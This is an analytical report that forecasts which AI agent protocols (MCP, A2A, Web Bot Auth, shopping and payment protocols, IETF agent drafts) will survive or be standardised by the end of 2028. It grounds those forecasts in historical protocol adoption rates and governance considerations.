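The W3C, which sets many web standards, has community groups that develop agent protocols, including a group connected with the Agent Network Protocol. Anyone can join these groups, and their reports are not W3C standards.

The Linux Foundation has more influence than the IETF over the protocols that developers use now, because it hosts MCP, A2A and AGNTCY. Its projects publish specifications and code together and can release new versions without the IETF's long review. Five versions of MCP were published between November 2024 and July 2026, one every five months on average (own calculation). The median RFC published in 2020 took more than three years. Faster releases let developers fix problems early but also leave many servers on old versions, as Wang and colleagues found.

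The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for AI agents rather than its own protocol. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) describes NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to promote trusted adoption of agents. The initiative has supported a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation and a request for comments on their security. This guidance could affect which protocols government agencies and their suppliers choose, but a concept paper does not require anyone to adopt a protocol.

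## Which AI agent protocols are likely to last?

MCP will very probably still be in wide use at the end of 2028. A2A will probably still have active maintainers, but it is much less certain to be widely used. Few of the agent drafts now at the IETF will have become RFCs by then. The probabilities below are this report's own forecasts, based on historical rates and adjusted for what is known about each protocol.

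### Which past cases are comparable?

Most IETF drafts about agents are individual drafts. In the early 2000s, about 7% of individual drafts became RFCs without a working group, and at most 24% became RFCs by any route. These rates should apply reasonably well to agent drafts because they go through the same groups and reviews as other drafts.

Web Bot Auth and AI Preferences have working groups, so the 47% publication rate for working-group drafts is a better initial estimate of their chances of publication. The IETF chartered the Web Bot Auth group to produce standards-track documents, and about 60% of published standards-track documents come into wide use.

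Companies launched MCP, A2A and the main payment protocols outside the IETF. The eight older cases suggest a rough success rate of 6% to 23% for such protocols, after allowing for survivorship bias. That range is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of success for a protocol with little visible use, such as the Agent Network Protocol.

The adoption rate for proposed protocols is much too low an estimate for MCP, which already has many users. A better guide is how often widely used protocols lose most of their use within two years. Six of the protocols discussed earlier started outside the IETF and reached wide use in at least one setting: robots.txt, CUBIC, SPDY, SOAP, IPX and AppleTalk. None lost most of that use within two years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives a risk of (0 + 1) / (6 + 2),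 or 12.5% (own calculation). The true risk may be higher, because people tend to forget protocols that were popular only briefly.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* points out that the Internet's protocols came from decades of publicly funded research, while companies developed agent protocols in months. By February 2026, 15 months after its launch, MCP had about 70,000 potential servers. The Internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. That comparison overstates how much faster MCP spread, since anyone can set up an MCP server in minutes, whereas a computer in the 1980s was a major purchase.

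Still, protocols seem to succeed or fail faster now. MCP won the support of Anthropic's main competitors in about a year, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A about five months after its release. The usual advice to wait 5 to 10 years before calling a protocol a failure is therefore probably too cautious for agent protocols. The IETF's publication times are a safer guide, because the IETF has not become faster.

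### How the leading protocols score

The table rates the main protocols on the features associated with deployment in the past, and on whether their implementers control software that many people use. The ratings are my judgements.

| Protocol | Incumbent | Who must support it | Adds value to other protocols? | Backward compatible? | Do implementers control many users' software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
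| MCP | Direct connections to services; command-line tools | The AI application and the server | Yes | Partly; many clients need both the old and new formats | Yes |
| A2A | Custom connections between agents | The agents at both ends | Yes; AP2 can run with it | No; version 1.0 broke older software | Partly |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, AP2 and Universal Commerce Protocol | Ordinary web checkout | Assistants, shops and payment companies | Partly | Shops can keep their existing checkout | Yes for assistants, no for most shops |
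| x402 | Cards, subscriptions and prepaid accounts | Buyer, seller and a payment service | A little | Older clients cannot pay | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Names in requests; lists of known addresses | The agent's operator and the website | Yes | Yes; a website can ignore the signature | Yes |
| AI Preferences | robots.txt | Websites and every major AI crawler | A little | Yes | Yes, but they may not want to comply |
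| Agent Network Protocol | A2A; ordinary web identity | Agents across many organisations | A little | Not applicable | No |

MCP and A2A barely differ on these features. Both face an incumbent, need support only at the two ends of a connection, and add value to other protocols. If they were standards-track RFCs, the shrunk likelihood ratios would give each a 61% chance of eventual success, the same as QUIC (own calculation). The case for MCP therefore rests on its existing users and on the AI companies that have built it into their main products.

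### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Each forecast below is for 31 December 2028. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the right probability, and anyone scoring them should use the midpoint.

| Forecast | Probability | Test | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP is still a common way for AI applications to reach tools | 88–96% | At least two of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can connect to MCP servers | Competing companies already support it |
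| Most public MCP servers accept the July 2026 format or a later one | 75–90% | A random sample from the official registry, among servers that reveal a version | New servers will mostly use new software |
| A2A is still maintained | 75–88% | A new release in 2028, and support on at least two of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Support is cheap to keep |
| A2A has wide public use | 15–35% | An independent study finds 10,000 working public A2A agents; no study counts as a no | Little public evidence of use; MCP may take over part of its job |
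| MCP and A2A become one specification | 7–15% | The foundation announces a merger | They share a foundation but do different jobs |
| At least one of the three shopping protocols in the table above ends or merges | 55–75% | An announcement, or no new release for 12 months | They overlap |
| x402 carries $100 million in one month | 10–25% | A blockchain count that excludes sellers paying themselves | Many listings, little evidence of sales |
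| A main Web Bot Auth specification is an RFC | 45–60% | The RFC index | Companies already use it, but the IETF is slow |
| The AI Preferences vocabulary is an RFC | 30–50% | The RFC index | Participants disagree about basic terms |
| The IETF has standardised messages or sessions between agents | 3–8% | A standards-track RFC on either subject | A new group would have two years at most |
| A major AI assistant supports the Agent Network Protocol | 2–6% | Official documentation for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | No major AI company backs it |

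The MCP forecast applies the 12.5% risk to each of the three assistants. If their makers decide independently, the chance that at least two drop MCP is about 4%. If all three always act together, that chance is 12.5% (own calculations). The true figure is probably in between, because the companies compete but would respond to many of the same problems.

The forecast for the new MCP format takes into account that existing servers may upgrade slowly. In a month, 27 of 422 old-format servers added the new format. At that rate, about 80% of those that stay online would have it by the end of 2028, or about half if the 16 servers under a single domain are left out (own calculations). Even then, new servers would probably bring the new format to a majority of all servers, because developers usually start with the latest official software.

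Huawei's deployment of A2A and cloud companies' support for it justify an estimate above the starting range of 6% to 23%. The main threat to A2A is MCP. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists messaging between agents and agent identity among its priorities. If MCP becomes good enough at handing over long tasks, developers who already use it will have less reason to add A2A. The test for wide use is also hard to pass because it misses agents inside companies.

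Web Bot Auth has perhaps a 75% chance of publication, better than the average working-group draft, because companies already use it. An average draft takes about 900 days from adoption to publication, so if the group adopted this one when it formed, publication would come around April 2028. Allowing for delays, there is perhaps a 70% chance that the draft, if it is ever published, is published by the end of 2028. The overall chance of publication by then is therefore about 53% (0.75 × 0.70). For AI Preferences, the chance of publication is lower, perhaps 55%, because its group has found it much harder to agree, but the chance of meeting that deadline if published is higher, perhaps 75%, because the group started earlier. Its overall chance is about 41%.

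### How many of today's agent drafts will become RFCs?

About 8% of today's agent drafts will probably become RFCs eventually, and about 3% by the end of 2028. Nobody has a complete list of these drafts, but Pilot Protocol's *IETF Internet-Drafts*, written by developers with drafts of their own, puts the number of individual drafts at more than 30 by spring 2026, close to the partial count of 34 in the previous section.

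Suppose that working groups adopt one agent draft in ten. The eventual publication rate is then:

0.10 × 0.468 + 0.90 × 0.069 = 0.109, or about 11%

The IETF is receiving many more new drafts but approving documents no faster than before, which could halve this figure to about 5%. The 8% estimate is midway between the two figures.

Most of these successes will come after 2028. A draft from mid-2026 will be about 900 days old at the end of that year, and roughly 35% of the RFCs in Huitema's 2018 sample were published within that time. Multiplying the 8% success rate by 0.35 gives a 2.8% chance of success by then (own calculations).

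In July 2026, the IETF listed 12 documents for agentproto, containing 11 distinct proposals because two are versions of the same one. If each proposal independently had a 2.8% chance of becoming an RFC by the end of 2028, the chance that none would is 73% (own calculation). But drafts on one subject tend to succeed or fail together, especially if they all depend on the same working group being formed, so 75% to 88% is a more reasonable forecast for no RFCs. Checking this forecast will require following drafts that change their names.

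The July meeting on agentproto gives mixed support for a higher estimate. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), 155 people thought the need for interoperability was clear and 30 did not. But when asked whether the problem was well understood, solvable and useful, 124 said yes and 72 said no. Forty-two people offered to implement the protocols, or 11% of the 368 on the IETF attendance list (own calculation), though many others did not answer that question.

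An individual draft that challenges a strong incumbent has much lower odds. In *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, Hood (2026) argues that HTTP lacks the vocabulary and identity features that agents need, and proposes a dedicated protocol for their traffic. Hood is submitting it through the Independent stream, so the 7% publication rate fits. By the shrunk ratios, AGTP's chance of wide use after publication is about 32% if it needs Internet-wide support, the same as IPv6, and 52% if it needs support only at the two ends. Multiplying these by the publication rate (0.069) gives an overall chance of 2% to 4% (own calculations). This may be too high, because the ratios come from standards-track RFCs and AGTP is meant to be Informational.

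### What other people predict

Published predictions disagree about how far agent protocols will consolidate. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) compares nine protocols and predicts that agents will use several layers of protocols rather than one common standard. Simple files would describe what agents can do, agents would run tools through MCP, and protocols such as the Agent Network Protocol or Agora would handle long exchanges between agents.

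The low probability of a merger between MCP and A2A agrees with that prediction. The forecast for the Agent Network Protocol conflicts with it, because the taxonomy compares what protocols are designed to do, while the forecast depends on who has adopted them. A protocol well suited to long conversations can still be adopted less widely than a simpler one that the major assistants support.

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) is more optimistic about A2A and says it is becoming the de facto standard for communication between agents in large companies. It bases this on A2A's list of supporters and its inclusion in the major cloud platforms, which are signs of availability rather than use.

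Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, expects a burst of experiments followed by a die-off. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) surveys 18 agent communication protocols. If 6% to 23% of them succeeded, one to four would come into wide use (own calculation). That is enough for a few layers with one or two protocols in each, so a die-off could still leave a layered system.

### Could AI-written adapters replace shared protocols?

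Marro and Torr (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that AI makes it cheap to connect services that use different formats. A language model can read the descriptions of two services, work out which fields correspond, and write code to convert between them, which used to take engineers weeks. If converters cost almost nothing, a company gains less from keeping its format closed, and people can use several services without losing contact with anyone. Marro and Torr expect this to weaken network effects.

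In the switching model, such converters are near-perfect gateways. They help new protocols that benefit their first users, but also protect incumbents that are easier to keep. As a result, more protocols can survive side by side, which is one reason A2A is much more likely to survive than to become widely used.

Some evidence suggests that supporting several protocols now takes little work. In *rewrite your cli for ai agents*, the developer of a command-line tool for Google's Workspace office software explains that the tool can also offer its commands through MCP. The tool builds both interfaces from the same machine-readable description, so the developer does not have to maintain two separate lists of commands.

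*The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) describes a standard from Ecma International, which also standardises JavaScript. The standard is easier to adopt because its gateways let companies keep their existing agents and tools, but formal approval does not bring users by itself. *From TCP/IP to MCP* reports that by the early 1990s, many of the committees writing the OSI standards were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP, which OSI was supposed to replace.

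Adapters can also introduce errors. Marro and Torr warn that a model may match the wrong fields or leave one out, and that the damage to the data may go unnoticed. A developer can test a converter once and reuse it, but changes to either service may break it later.

An adapter can translate a message, but it cannot replace a commitment that a bank or an agent's operator has not made. If a bank does not accept AP2's signed mandates, converting a mandate to another format will not make the bank accept it. If an agent's operator has not published a key, no converter can prove who runs the agent. Network effects should therefore remain stronger in payment and identity than in simple data exchange. Marro and Torr still want open protocols, with adapters between MCP, A2A and their successors to protect against fragmentation.

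### Can agents use command lines and ordinary websites instead?

Many programmers let their agents run command-line tools, which are programs that accept typed commands. Zechner (2025) argues that many MCP servers repeat what these tools already do. For example, GitHub's MCP server duplicates functions of GitHub's own command-line program. Servers can also offer dozens of tools and return unnecessary output. The tool descriptions and output take up space in the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, and can make the agent perform worse.

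This is a serious objection for coding agents, which usually have access to a command line. The Google Workspace tool's developer also thinks command lines are increasingly the easiest way for agents to reach other systems. But the tool supports MCP too, so even someone who prefers command lines found a reason to offer both.

The objection is weaker for other uses. A chat assistant on a phone usually has no command line for installing a company's software, and a business may not want to give an agent such broad access. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP was originally designed for one application talking to a program on the same computer, where command lines compete most directly. The July 2026 revision made MCP easier to run on large groups of remote servers, where it has a clearer advantage. MCP downloads have also grown rapidly since Zechner made the argument.

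Agents can also use websites as people do, by reading pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Marro and Torr report that agents' best success rate on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. Every major AI lab has also released an agent that can use a browser. On this view, a shop does not need to adopt a shopping protocol, because an agent can use the shop's normal checkout.

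That makes existing web pages very hard for the shopping protocols to displace. A shop that does nothing can still receive orders from agents, so it will adopt a new protocol only if that brings more sales, fewer errors or less fraud. This is one reason to expect some of the three shopping protocols to merge or disappear. But Marro and Torr accept that using web pages is less efficient than a direct connection, and a minor change to a page can break an agent's routine.

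Website owners may also refuse to cooperate. Many prohibit automated access in their terms of service, and Cloudflare offers a system that leads unwanted crawlers through pages of useless text. If agents use ordinary websites more, honest agent operators will need a way to prove who they are. Web Bot Auth's charter covers automated visitors to websites meant for people and excludes connections between agents. The success of browser agents would therefore help Web Bot Auth but hurt some agent protocols.

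Participants at the agentproto meeting raised a similar objection. They asked why a protocol should manage a conversation's context when the agents could do it themselves, and one suggested that this was a problem for applications. They do not seem to have settled the question, which is another reason to give a session standard a low probability.

### Does control by a few companies make adoption fragile?

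Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI make many of the most widely used AI applications, so they can quickly bring a protocol to a huge number of people. They can also quickly withdraw it. Google did the first with QUIC and the second with Token Binding.

The same four companies have considerable power over MCP's future. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP*, each of the Agentic AI Foundation's eight top-tier members has a seat on its governing board. These four companies hold half of those seats, and Amazon Web Services, Block, Bloomberg and Cloudflare hold the rest. The foundation's charter allows no more than eight top-tier members. All the members in the next tier share one seat, and lower-tier members have none. MCP also has two lead maintainers with lifetime appointments and "ultimate authority" over its direction.

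Comparable Linux Foundation projects spread power more widely. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts AI software, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts cloud computing software, both give lower-tier members board seats. At the IETF, a committee of ten randomly selected participants appoints many of the leaders, although companies can gain influence by paying people to take part.

Concentrated control probably makes MCP more likely to survive for two years but less likely to survive for ten. In the short run, no single company can end it, because competitors would keep supporting the servers their customers use, a protection that Token Binding lacked. Over a longer period, the leading companies could agree on a replacement and move most users to it without asking anyone else. HTTP/2 replaced SPDY in a similar way, and users hardly noticed.

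Security flaws could also damage MCP. One of its methods for registering applications with servers is particularly hard to implement safely. *From TCP/IP to MCP* cites a study that found a flaw in 96.6% of the tested servers that used authorisation. The maintainers introduced a better method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing servers would still work.

In the past, such flaws seem to have slowed improvement more often than they drove users away. The IETF published the specification for HTTPS in 2000, yet half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017. HTTPS spread after browsers began warning people about insecure sites and free certificates became available. AI companies could put similar pressure on MCP servers, for example by having their applications warn users about unverified ones.

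### Is a three-year standards process too slow?

The length of the IETF process matters very little for MCP and A2A, because neither needs an RFC, but it matters much more for new IETF proposals for agent communication.

The IETF moved more slowly in 2026 than the maintainers of MCP. In January, the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) was still about identifying which standards agents needed. Slides for the IETF (2026) meeting in March predicted that a proposal for a working group would be ready by July. The proposal was ready by then, but participants rejected its initial scope. One participant at the July meeting asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. During the same period, the maintainers of MCP finished redesigning how clients and servers communicate.

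AI tools may speed up parts of the process. A co-chair used an AI agent to compile the draft minutes of that meeting from notes, chat messages and slides. But most of the delay comes before the IETF-wide last call, while groups discuss what a protocol should do, and competing companies still need time to agree. AI can write a protocol draft in minutes, but more drafts could slow agreement because participants would have more to read.

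A slow process suits some parts of agent communication, such as methods for signing requests and proving identity, better than others. These methods need careful security review, many protocols can use them, and they don't have to change whenever a new AI model appears. The IETF has made the most progress in this area, with Web Bot Auth and its work on authorisation.

The IETF can also take on a protocol after it has gained users, as it did with QUIC. It is now doing so with the Authenticated Transfer Protocol, which the social network Bluesky uses. The protocol had an IETF working group by November 2026, and the agenda for that month's IETF meeting included its data format and web addresses. If MCP or A2A took the same route in 2027, the first RFC would probably appear after 2028, but developers could keep using the existing versions in the meantime.
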